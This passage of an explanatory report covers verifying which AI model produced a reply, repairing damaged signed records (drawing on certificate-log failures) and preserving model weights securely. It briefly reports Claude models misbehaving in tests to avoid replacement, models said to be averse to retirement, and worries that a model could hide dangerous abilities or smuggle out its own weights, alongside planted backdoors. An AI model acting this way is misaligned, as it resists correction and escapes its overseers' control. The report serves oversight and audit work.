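| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens, plus a single download of 6.5 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds at full speed, which it reaches by proving 24 requests together. Proving the whole batch takes nearly four minutes, so a proof would normally arrive well after the reply.

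Proving every reply would still be too expensive for most services. With a million requests a day, Aldane would generate almost 19 terabytes of proofs daily and have to renew its commitment every 16 days. Spot checks would be far cheaper. If customers randomly chose one reply in a hundred after receiving it, proving those replies would add about 72% to the GPU time, measured as in the table. If Aldane substituted heron-mini in a tenth of its replies, the chance that 100 such checks would all miss the substitution is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

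The prototype can't yet do this for a normal chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and only *mixture-of-experts* models, which use part of the network for each token. It also requires whole-number arithmetic and no randomness in the choice of words, while ordinary services use decimal arithmetic and often add randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the model, and none matched that version's first choice of token throughout. An honest provider that served Llama in the usual way would therefore fail an exact check.

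In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to remove several of these limits. The design covers normal arithmetic and random sampling, and keeps the provider's own instructions and the model's hidden reasoning secret. In calibration on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations, which suggests that honest providers would pass. The claim that dishonest providers would fail depends on Song's mathematical proofs, which a computer has checked.

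Anthropic's team also used computer-checked mathematics for FlashProve, but the resulting guarantees cover a slow reference program, not the fast one meant for daily use. The two programs gave matching results on every test proof. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, which the prototype doesn't prevent.

A method that takes less computation may be enough when a second party already has the weights. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes, and another provider can check them with a fraction of the original computation. This would suit an open model that several companies serve, but Aldane would have to share Heron's weights with the checker.

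FlashProve's proof shows which model answered, but not how it was trained. If an intruder planted a backdoor in Heron before Aldane made the commitment, every later reply would still come with a valid proof. The commitment becomes useful for safety when an outside tester examines the same committed weights and names them in the test report. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, argues that an auditor could then tell whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated. Developers could also detect an insider who tampered with a model in service.

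Such proofs would have exposed some of Fable's hidden safeguards. Extra fine-tuning changes the weights and a steering vector changes the calculation, so a reply that Anthropic weakened in either way should fail a check against the original model. A modified prompt is harder to detect. Commercial services routinely add instructions that users never see, and if a proof allows for secret instructions, a provider could use them to weaken replies. To prevent this, the provider would have to commit to its standard instructions in advance and prove that it used them unchanged. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

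The methods differ greatly in price, and each depends on someone's honesty or on some technical assumption:

| Method | What it can prove | Main costs | Whom or what people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprints (Cisco) | Two models probably share an origin | Little computing; access to the weights | Whoever supplies the weights and runs the comparison |
| Lineage attestation (Shang and colleagues) | One model is probably a fine-tuned version of another | Training the comparison software; access to both models and the parent's starting weights | An authority that sees both models, and whoever kept the starting weights |
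| Proof-of-learning | An auditor can reproduce selected steps of a claimed training run | Many checkpoints; repeating part of the training | The auditor, and the absence of a forged history |
| Proof-of-training-data | Selected checkpoints fit the data the developer claims to have used | The same, plus showing the auditor all the data | The auditor, and the absence of small hidden additions |
| Hardware attestation with EVOLVE | The requested model's code produced the answer | 1.07 to 2.13 times the running time in small tests | The processor's maker, whoever guards the machine, and whoever reviewed the code |
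| *TOPLOC* | The provider used the expected model and prompt | A fraction of the original computation | A second party that has the weights |
| FlashProve | The committed weights produced a particular reply | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time; a 19 MB proof that takes 17 seconds to check | The cryptography and the checking program |

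## Whether damaged records can be repaired without allowing falsification

Suppose a disk fault in 2028 damages Aldane's report of the test that Heron failed in March 2026. An administrator who can overwrite the report can restore a good copy, but can just as easily substitute a false one. If nobody can overwrite the report, Aldane's managers can't falsify it, but the damage may be permanent.

Storage engineers have good reason to want to be able to repair damaged records, because disks, software and people fail all the time in a large system. Auditors have good reason to refuse, because someone who falsified a record could blame a storage fault. How much the two sides conflict depends on when the damage happens. If a record is damaged after somebody has signed its digest, anyone can check the repair against that digest. But a digest signed after the damage matches the damaged record, so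 a correct repair would fail the check.

### Copies, backups and pieces

*Replication* means keeping several copies of a record and applying every change to all of them. It protects the record from a broken disk but not from a mistaken deletion, because the system applies the deletion to every copy.

Keeping several live copies of a record gives little protection against a wrong command. The certificate company DigiCert learned this in September 2022, while moving its Yeti logs of web certificates to a larger group of database servers. According to *Yeti CT log database issue* (Rowley, 2022), staff accidentally sent a delete command to every server in both the old group and the new one. They noticed at once, but the command had already finished everywhere. DigiCert rescued the two smallest logs within hours. It also recovered a third, after finding five certificates missing, but the largest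 had too many entries to save. Chrome then stopped accepting the two larger logs, as DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*.

A *backup* is a dated copy that doesn't change when the original does. If an engineer deletes the March report on Tuesday, Monday's backup still has it. This works only if the command or password used to delete the report can't also delete the backup.

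*Write-once storage* prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. It would have stopped both DigiCert's accident and Aldane's managers. It also preserves mistakes, so the only way to correct a file is to add a new one beside it. Disks in a write-once system still break, so Aldane would need more than one copy there too.

*Erasure coding* protects a file with less storage than full copies. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 4 and 7. Aldane treats them as heights at positions 1 and 2, draws a straight line through them, and reads off the height at position 3, which is 10. It then stores 4, 7 and 10 in three different places. Any two points determine the line, so any two of the numbers restore the file. For a file of six numbers, Aldane would draw a curve through six points and read off three more, and any six of the nine would restore the file.

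Each piece needs its own digest to show which piece to throw away if one is damaged. Without digests, if a fault changes the 10 to a 12 and Aldane restores the file from the 4 and the 12, it gets 8 instead of 7, with no warning.

None of these designs helps if nobody notices that a copy has gone bad. Engineers therefore regularly reread stored files and compare them with their digests, a process called *scrubbing*. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study by the storage company NetApp that followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months. The study found more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched their checksums. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only scrubbing caught them.

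### The chance of losing every copy

Suppose Aldane has a 1% chance of losing a given copy of heron-chat-4bit in a year. With three copies that fail independently, the chance of losing all three in that year is 0.01³, or one in a million. If nobody replaces lost copies for ten years, the chance of losing a given copy rises to 9.6%, and the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 1,100.

If Aldane rereads every copy monthly and replaces any bad one, it is much less likely to lose the file, because all three copies would have to fail in the same month. The chance of that is (0.01/12)³ for each month, or about 1 in 144 million for the year.

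With a code that can rebuild the file from any six of nine pieces, Aldane loses the file only if at least four pieces fail. There are 126 ways to choose four pieces from nine, so the chance of loss is about 126 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁵, or 1.2 in a million. The code is almost as safe as three copies and needs half the space.

Now add a shared cause, such as a delete command that reaches everything, with a chance of 0.1% a year:

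| Arrangement | Space for a 35 GB file | Yearly chance of loss, independent faults only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 35 GB | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| Three copies, no repair during the year | 105 GB | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| Three copies, checked monthly | 105 GB | 1 in 144,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any six of nine pieces, no repair during the year | 52.5 GB | 1 in 826,000 | 1 in 999 |

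The shared cause makes the other differences almost irrelevant. A fourth copy under the same administrators would add cost and give thieves another target, while the total risk would stay at about 1 in 1,000. Protecting one of the three existing copies from the shared cause would help far more.

The 0.1% figure is only an example, but shared causes of failure are common in practice. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, ran four redundant servers for looking up internet addresses. After it upgraded the last of them, all four stopped answering queries about outside addresses, and its certificate service was down for nearly eight hours, according to *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025). In December, a network change cut off some of its machines. The system should have tolerated losing that many, but a misconfigured database reacted badly and the service failed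 again, according to Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025).

Logs that run in truly separate regions can keep working when one region fails. When a database service failed in one of Amazon's cloud regions in October 2025, the Let's Encrypt log that depended on that region stopped accepting entries for over two hours. *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that the organisation's main logs, which use several regions, were unaffected. Aldane would also need separate administrators for each region, because a single command could still delete everything if one password controlled both.

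Codes suit large checkpoints better than small reports. With codes, Aldane would need nine independent places instead of three and would have to reach six of them to read anything. To rebuild a lost 5.8-gigabyte piece, it would have to read 35 gigabytes. A test report is so small that full copies take up almost no storage, and a custodian holding one can read it without help from the others.

### Weights that were wrong before anyone hashed them

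The methods above protect a file only once someone has computed its digest. Faulty processors can damage the weights earlier, during training. *Silent data corruption* is a wrong result from hardware that reports no error. Memory chips carry spare bits for detecting such errors, but those bits don't check the processor's arithmetic.

Silent data corruption regularly disrupts large training runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that Google had such disruptions about every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and that Meta had six in a 54-day run.

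Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits during the training of small language models. A computer stores each number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Such flips can change a number enormously. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in the common 16-bit format turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many such errors are easy to notice because training breaks down or the error rate jumps, and the researchers could limit the damage by repeating the last training step.

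Subtler errors are worse for the records. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the usual measure of training error can stay close to that of an error-free run while the weights drift away from the correct ones. If this happened to heron-base, Aldane would save the wrong weights, compute a correct digest of them and sign it. Every copy would match that digest, so checking the copies would not reveal the error.

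Developers can catch some corruption by comparing the replicas of a model that should stay identical during a large training run. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically hashing each replica's weights. These checks exposed a machine that was doing faulty arithmetic and a bug in the program that saves checkpoints, which had left one replica with numbers in a different format from the rest. The faulty machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, so a fault found today may also have affected older models.

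Replicas can have matching digests and still share an error, because they combine their calculations before each update and one machine's mistake can reach all of them equally. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) repeats selected calculations on several machines with the same inputs and looks for a machine that disagrees with the majority. It certifies a checkpoint only if these repeats showed no disagreement, and after a failure it returns to a certified checkpoint rather than simply the newest one. To save time, it checks only a rotating sample of the work, so a certificate is strong evidence, but not proof, that the checkpoint is free of such errors.

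Such checks take extra computing time. ByteDance's engineers also repeat calculations to find faulty machines, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) acknowledges that this adds significant overhead. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects only the calculations where faults do the most harm, which added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time for two small models.

A checkpoint's entry should include its digest and how much of its training somebody checked. If Aldane learns in 2027 that a faulty machine helped train heron-base, it can't repair the weights and keep the old digest. It can retrain from the last certified checkpoint, but the result is a new model that needs its own name, digest and tests. The old entry should stay, with a warning, because heron-base was the model that people used.

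### Pythia's mislabelled checkpoints

A file can also match its digest but have the wrong label. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from throughout training so that others could study how models develop. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), one such study, required every checkpoint of a model to have a different digest. The standard 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because files with different step numbers contained identical weights. The files loaded normally and had the right size. Without the check, the researchers would have measured the same weights several times and concluded that nothing had changed during training.

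Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced Pythia 2.8b through five generations of public copies. The first two had no noticeable problems, but the standard version was corrupt in each of the next three. The early copies can't simply replace the damaged ones because the two groups seem to come from different training runs. A signed manifest from the original training would have let anyone check whether a copy had the right weights for each step. EleutherAI has begun fixing the files.

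Li also found a probable error in the lineage. According to EleutherAI's records, it trained a second version of the model on data without duplicates. Li retrained that version briefly on both datasets, and including the duplicates consistently brought the results a little closer to the published weights. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If EleutherAI changed the entry without comment, nobody could later tell what it had believed when it published the model, or why it changed its mind. A dated correction beside the old entry would preserve both.

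### Testing whether a backup works

A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete, encrypted with a lost key or readable only by software that no longer runs. Aldane could test for this by choosing old records at random and restoring them on a clean machine disconnected from the live system. It would compare their digests with the signed ones, then check whether the models load and run.

The sample of backups tested has to be fairly large. If 1% of Aldane's backups are unreadable, a test of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one unreadable backup, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. An outsider should choose the sample, because otherwise Aldane could test only the backups it knows are good.

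How long a restoration takes matters, as well as whether it succeeds. The 1,000 checkpoints that proof-of-learning would require for a model of Heron's size would fill 140 terabytes and take 39 hours to restore at a gigabyte per second. After an update went wrong at the internet company INWX, part of its main storage system became inaccessible. INWX's *When the Storage System Goes Down* reports that no data was lost and that the company had redundant backups, but still wanted to avoid a full restoration.

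There is little public evidence about what AI developers do here. Poolside's system automatically restarts training from the latest checkpoint after a failure, which frequently tests the newest files. These restarts don't test older records such as a two-year-old test report, which accident investigators are much more likely to need than the latest checkpoint.

### What happened to the web's certificate logs

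The logs of web certificates are the best public evidence on repair. Each is an append-only log with a Merkle tree, outsiders check it constantly, and operators usually explain failures in public. Andrew Ayer, a software engineer who runs a monitoring service for the logs, has counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, he classes 16 as fatal, meaning the log had to close. In the most common kind of fatal failure, with six cases, the log issued a signed receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer attributes the start of only two of the 23 failures to a cosmic ray.

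One of those was DigiCert's Yeti 2022. On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a top digest for the log's first 65,569,149 entries that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the problem to a single entry. The certificate was fine, but its digest in the tree was wrong. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct digest in turn and found that one flip produced the digest in the tree. Something had changed that bit before DigiCert signed the tree head.

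In Nessie 2024, another DigiCert log, the bit flipped in the part of an entry that holds a website's public key. The tree contained the correct digest of the damaged entry, so the log was consistent, but the entry no longer matched the real certificate. Chrome retired this log in May 2023.

Oak 2022, a log run by Let's Encrypt, survived having 370 bad entries. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, traces them to December 2021, when Let's Encrypt split the database behind its logs and its copying tool missed some rows. The tree's digests were in a separate table and remained intact. Before engineers could restore the missing rows, some of the certificates in them were submitted again, and the database created new rows for them with later dates. The old entries then pointed to the new rows. When Let's Encrypt restored the missing data, its software skipped these certificates because they didn't seem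 to be missing. Most or all of the repeat submissions had come from Let's Encrypt's own monitoring program.

The toy log used earlier, with eight entries and a signed top digest of 39, makes the difference between the three cases clear. Suppose the fault affects entry 3, whose correct digest is 85:

| Case | Entry 3 in storage | Digest of the stored entry | Digest in the tree | Signed top digest |
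|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy log | Correct | 85 | 85 | 39 |
| Oak 2022 | Wrong | 44 | 85 | 39 |
| Yeti 2022 | Correct | 85 | 84 | 76 |
| Nessie 2024 | Wrong | 44 | 44 | 56 |

In Oak's case, the operator puts back the correct entry and everything matches again. In Yeti's case, the operator would have to find an entry with digest 84, which is easy with the toy function but infeasible with SHA-256. The operator could instead sign a new head of 39 for the same eight entries, but this would contradict the head already signed, and a dishonest operator would produce the same contradiction. Nessie's case has the same problem, since the correct entry would no longer fit the tree.

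Let's Encrypt scanned 160 million entries in just under eight hours and compared the suspicious ones with a copy of the log that Google keeps. Fetching the correct data for the 370 damaged entries took 12 seconds, and engineers finished the repair within days. Let's Encrypt was able to rewrite entries, but nobody had to trust it or Google, because only the original data would produce the digests already in the signed tree.

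The damage had gone unnoticed for more than three months. Gable explains that most monitors read only new entries, so a dishonest log operator could show them the right data at first and give everyone else false data later. He proposes rereading the whole log regularly, which is the same as scrubbing. Aldane's auditors would have to recheck old reports as well as check new ones.

Chrome retired the Yeti 2022 log even though O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Had the log stayed in use, the bad digest would have kept causing errors for anyone who checked that part of it. Retiring it also caused little disruption, because browsers already required each certificate to have receipts from at least two logs, and a retired log's old receipts still counted towards the total. Aldane could get the same protection by entering each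 digest in two logs with different operators.

Other cases mostly fit the same pattern. In 2025 a software bug put wrong data into two entries of the log Halloumi 2026h2, and IPng retired the log and opened a successor under a new name. At the end of March 2026, Sectigo's log Elephant 2026h1 began to produce errors because its index, the part of the database used to find entries, was corrupted. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, reports that Sectigo rebuilt the index from the entries in about 23 hours, but errors returned within two weeks and stopped only after Sectigo moved the log to another machine. Everything in an index can be derived from the entries, so Aldane could rebuild a broken registry index in the same way, provided it also replaced any faulty hardware.

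In 2025 Ayer noticed that some entries in Cloudflare's new Raio logs lacked part of the chain of certificates that links a website to a trusted issuer. The fault was easy to fix because, as Valenta (2025) noted in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, the tree's digests don't cover this field, so Cloudflare could rewrite it. For the same reason, the tree would not have revealed a false rewrite. If Aldane wants some fields in its records to remain editable, such as a contact address, it should keep them out of the signed part and make sure that nothing important depends on them.

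Lost entries are harder to repair than altered ones. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log began dropping certificates in March 2025 because its database was overloaded. Alerts began on March 20, but nobody acted on them until March 31 (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). According to DeBlasio, Chrome's checks exposed the loss because websites had receipts for certificates missing from the log. When the same thing happened to Nessie 2023, nobody could compile a full list of the affected certificates (Thompson, 2023, *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023*). Ayer recommends that logs issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry.

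DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log had an overloaded database in April 2025, and the company paused submissions and added 12 database servers (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*). Chrome retired the log in July for "unrecoverable errors", but Ibarra Lopez (2025) doesn't give their cause in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*. The errors may have been unrelated to the overload.

### Repairing a model record

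These cases suggest a rule for model records. If a file no longer matches its signed digest, anyone may replace it with a copy that does. The copy can come from a custodian, a customer or even a competitor, because it can be checked against the digest. If the signed digest is wrong or the signed record is false, nobody should change the original, and the developer should add a correction alongside it.

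| Damage | Repair | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A fault changes heron-chat-4bit after signing | Restore any copy with the signed digest | That the digests match |
| The registry's index breaks | Rebuild it from the signed records | That each name leads to the same digest as before |
| Aldane signs a wrong digest or a false report | Add a signed correction and keep the original | That both are there, and whether the evidence supports the change |
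| Every copy of a report disappears | None; add a signed statement of the loss | That a report with that digest once existed |
| Nobody recorded a step | Add a late entry with its real date | That the entry is late |

Suppose a software bug swaps two columns, and Aldane signs a report that Heron refused 18% of dangerous requests when it actually refused 81%. The correction should identify the old report by its digest and give the new report's digest, the reason and the date. It should also point to evidence that existed before the dispute, such as Heron's raw answers, whose digest Aldane logged on the day of the test. An auditor could count the refusals in those answers to confirm the 81%. Without the raw answers, the correction would look the same as replacing a failed March test with a pass, and an auditor should be equally suspicious of it.

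A restored backup can also falsify the records even when every file in it is genuine. If Aldane restores its registry from a copy made before the March test, the failed report vanishes, and the name "Heron" may point to last year's weights again. The remaining digests all still match, so to catch the change an auditor has to compare the restored registry with the latest tree head that witnesses have countersigned. In the toy log, a backup with six entries has a top digest of 13, while the witnesses have already countersigned 39 for eight entries, so two entries are missing. Ayer's list includes a log that failed in 2017 after a botched database recovery left it with inconsistent tree heads.

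In 2025, Google's certificate business used its own audit tool and found that it had issued a certificate without recording a required step. Google Trust Services' *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) reports that the company revoked the certificate and disclosed that the record was missing. If Aldane found that heron-chat-4bit had no test report, the equivalent would be to withdraw the model until somebody had tested it. Writing a report from memory and backdating it would be falsification, even if every figure in it were correct.

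A superseded record is useful only while people can still read it. DigiCert kept the third Yeti log online for download after retiring it. When the company prepared to shut down a number of old logs in 2026, an outside archive had already copied all but a few of them (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert*). Aldane's corrected reports would need a similar archive.

### How far the comparison holds

The rule for altered files should apply fully to AI records, since it depends only on the hash function. It works for a 35-gigabyte model as well as for a certificate, as long as a good copy exists somewhere. Good copies are much harder to secure for AI records. Certificates are small and public, and Google happened to have a copy of Oak. Heron's test reports are secret, and there may be no copy outside Aldane.

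Closing a bad log is also easier with web certificates, because they expire and a website can get a new one from another issuer. Heron's records have to last ten years, and nobody can repeat the March test as it was in March. AI developers would therefore have to correct bad logs more often than certificate log operators do, rather than close them and start new ones.

The bigger difference is motive. Ayer describes the log failures he has seen as innocent operational mistakes, and DigiCert gained nothing from a flipped bit. Aldane, however, might gain a great deal from calling an unwelcome report corrupt. The history of certificate logs is good evidence that signed digests make honest repair safe, but weak evidence of how well auditors would recognise a dishonest correction. Ayer's count also understates how often repair succeeds, because it leaves out recoverable faults like Oak's.

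Drills would provide better evidence. An outside team could secretly damage some of a developer's records, delete others, and submit a few false corrections along with genuine ones. This would show how many records the developer could restore to match their signed digests and how many false corrections the auditors caught. Developers could also publish how often they have to correct a signed record. If they make only a few corrections a year, an auditor can investigate every one, and forbidding changes to signed records would do little harm. If they make hundreds a month, a false correction would be easy to hide among the honest ones, and developers would have to reduce their error rate before anyone could rely on open correction.

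## How many copies of the weights to keep

Aldane can repair a damaged model only if a good copy still exists, so it has a reason to keep several. But each copy is another place someone could steal the weights from. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it on a large scale. Loss and theft are both permanent, since Aldane can't train exactly the same model twice and can't recall weights that have spread across the internet.

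US government advice gives developers reasons both to keep copies of the weights and to limit how many they keep. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, breaks the controls its operator has set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to preserve the weights as far as an investigation requires and to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy them.

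The number of stored copies matters most for models that nobody is using. If 200 servers run heron-chat-4bit, one more copy in a vault hardly adds to the places a thief could attack, and Aldane is unlikely to lose the model by accident. Once Aldane retires Heron and wipes the servers, only the stored copies are left to lose or steal. Customers never use heron-base directly, so it may exist in only two or three places from the start.

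### What a record is worth without the weights

A provenance record identifies a model by its digest, which is useful only to someone who has a file to compare it with. If Aldane deletes every copy of Heron, nobody can check the weights against the record or test how they behave.

Suppose the hospital that sues Aldane in 2028 suspects a fault that nobody tested for in 2026. If the weights still exist, an expert could confirm that they match the signed digest and then ask the model new questions. Otherwise, the expert would have only the answers that Aldane recorded at the time. The record would still show what Aldane claimed and when, but nobody could test those claims against the model.

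Stored weights can also partly make up for a missing report. Aldane's managers deleted the report of the failed March test, but a custodian with the March weights and the same version of the test could run it again. The scores might differ a little, but a model that failed badly in March would probably fail again.

Good records can reduce the number of files worth copying. If Aldane recorded the compression as fully as Liu and Tsai's work requires, it could store only heron-chat, which fills 140 gigabytes, and rebuild heron-chat-4bit when needed. It should test a rebuild before deleting heron-chat-4bit, because a rebuilt file doesn't always match the original. Aldane can't rebuild heron-chat from the 4-bit version, because compression discards information.

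### What developers have promised

The retention rules in EU, California and New York law cover documents, so outsiders depend mainly on developers' promises to preserve the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript with the weights.

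Anthropic gave four reasons. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid replacement. Some users value a particular older model, and researchers can still learn from past models. The fourth reason, which the company called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

None of the four reasons concerns audits or accident investigations, and the promise has gaps that would matter to an investigator. If Aldane made the same promise, it wouldn't cover a model that failed its safety tests and never went into use, and it might not cover heron-base or the training checkpoints.

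Anthropic also didn't say how many copies it keeps, where they are, who holds the keys or how often anyone checks the files. A company with one unchecked copy could believe it was keeping a promise to preserve the weights long after the disk had failed. Storage is a small part of the expense. Anthropic calls preservation a low-cost step, but says the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

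Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request. Anthropic did not promise to do this for every later model. When a model stays in service, users would soon notice if its weights no longer loaded. However, the weights also stay on working servers, where they are more exposed than in a vault.

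Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October, a user called BlueBeba was still asking the company to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to publish GPT-4o's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The request suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had no public policy of this kind.

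Publishing the weights would almost eliminate the risk of loss, because many people would keep copies. It would also give the model to anyone who wanted to steal it. Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish its old models, because they contain trade secrets.

### When the company closes or the model is dangerous

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights until it is safe to release them. An escrow agreement like the one for documents could provide for this, but the custodian would be guarding something that cost far more to make and that foreign intelligence services want.

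Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that some weights should not be kept. Safety tests can miss dangerous abilities, and a capable model might hide them. If Anthropic discovered after releasing a model that it was extremely good at designing biological weapons, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, he argues, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related AI could smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve weights.

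A reader replied that the company could keep such a model in a heavily guarded facility with no network connection. Safety researchers could study it there for a time, and the company could set a date for permanent deletion. This would remove much of the danger, since a remote hacker can't reach a file on a disconnected drive and the file can't run by itself. A dishonest guard could still steal the drive, and researchers would have to run the model to study it.

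A deletion date also conflicts with a promise to keep every released model for the life of the company. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* recommends qualifying such promises, partly for Häggström's reason. But if Aldane alone decided which models were too dangerous to keep, it could use that power to destroy evidence. An outside tester should have to agree before a model is deleted, and the model's digest and test results should stay on record.

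Concern for the models' own welfare adds little to the case for extra copies. *Meditations on Digital Minds* compares storing weights to preserving a dead person's DNA, which doesn't keep that person alive. On one view of what an AI mind might be, Anthropic would have to preserve every piece of hardware that ran the model, which would be prohibitively expensive. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement, but they would still be retired if Anthropic stored a second or third copy.

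### What RAND asks of developers

The research organisation RAND grades the security of weights on five levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 methods of attack, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce within six to 12 months.

Leading developers may not have reached this level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that assessments cited by the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers.

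RAND adapted the 262 controls from a NIST catalogue. The catalogue's control on backups, reproduced in NIST Mapper's *System Backup (CP-9)*, requires organisations to make backups and to protect the backups' confidentiality, integrity and availability. RAND's summary doesn't list the adapted controls individually, so the catalogue is only a guide to what level 3 requires.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole life of an AI system. Its controls for weights include regular backups in secure places, integrity checks with hashes and signatures, a central inventory of production models, and isolated storage. RAND (2024) urged developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Extra copies that nobody monitors are a recognised weakness, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary of the attacks.

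Aldane can follow all of this advice at once, but doing so involves trade-offs. Keeping the copies on fewer systems makes theft harder, but one fire or mistaken command can then destroy more of them. Integrity checks are also awkward for isolated storage, because somebody has to read each file regularly.

Aldane can ease the second conflict by signing two digests, one of the weights and one of the encrypted file. A guard without the key can then check an encrypted copy for damage. That check doesn't show that anyone still has a working key, so Aldane also has to decrypt a copy from time to time.

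RAND's levels are also a poor measure of protection against loss. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the work focused specifically on the confidentiality of weights. A high rating wouldn't show that Aldane could recover Heron after a fire.

The strictest security level could slow recovery. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, proposes keeping weights in enclaves cut off from outside networks. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing data slows any theft. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 162 days to extract heron-chat, or 41 days to extract the 4-bit version. Aldane could keep a second copy in another enclave, but would have to carry it there on encrypted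 drives.

### Encrypted copies and lost keys

Encryption lets Aldane store a copy with people it doesn't fully trust. It scrambles the file with a secret key, typically 256 bits long, so a thief who takes only the drive can't read it. But if Aldane loses the key, it can't read any of the copies encrypted with that key, however many it has.

Copying the key brings back the original problem, because a thief needs only one copy. Aldane can avoid this with *secret sharing*, which splits a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can restore it.

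Suppose the key is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to restore it. Aldane picks two random numbers, 15 and 4, and gives holder number *x* the value of 42 + 15*x* + 4*x*². It does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 101:

```
holder 1:  42 + 15 +   4 =  61
holder 2:  42 + 30 +  16 =  88
holder 3:  42 + 45 +  36 = 123, so 22
holder 4:  42 + 60 +  64 = 166, so 65
holder 5:  42 + 75 + 100 = 217, so 15
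```

Aldane then destroys the two random numbers and its own copy of the key. If holders 1 and 2 lose their shares, the other three can still restore it. They multiply their shares by 10, −15 and 6, which depend only on the holders' numbers, and add the results:

```
10×22 − 15×65 + 6×15 = −665
−665 + 7×101 = 42
```

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that it equals 20 plus holder 3's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 100, so the key could also be any of those numbers. Erasure coding uses similar mathematics, but there some of the pieces contained parts of the file. Real keys need a prime much larger than 101.

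Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of losing their share in a year and a separate 1% chance of having a thief copy it:

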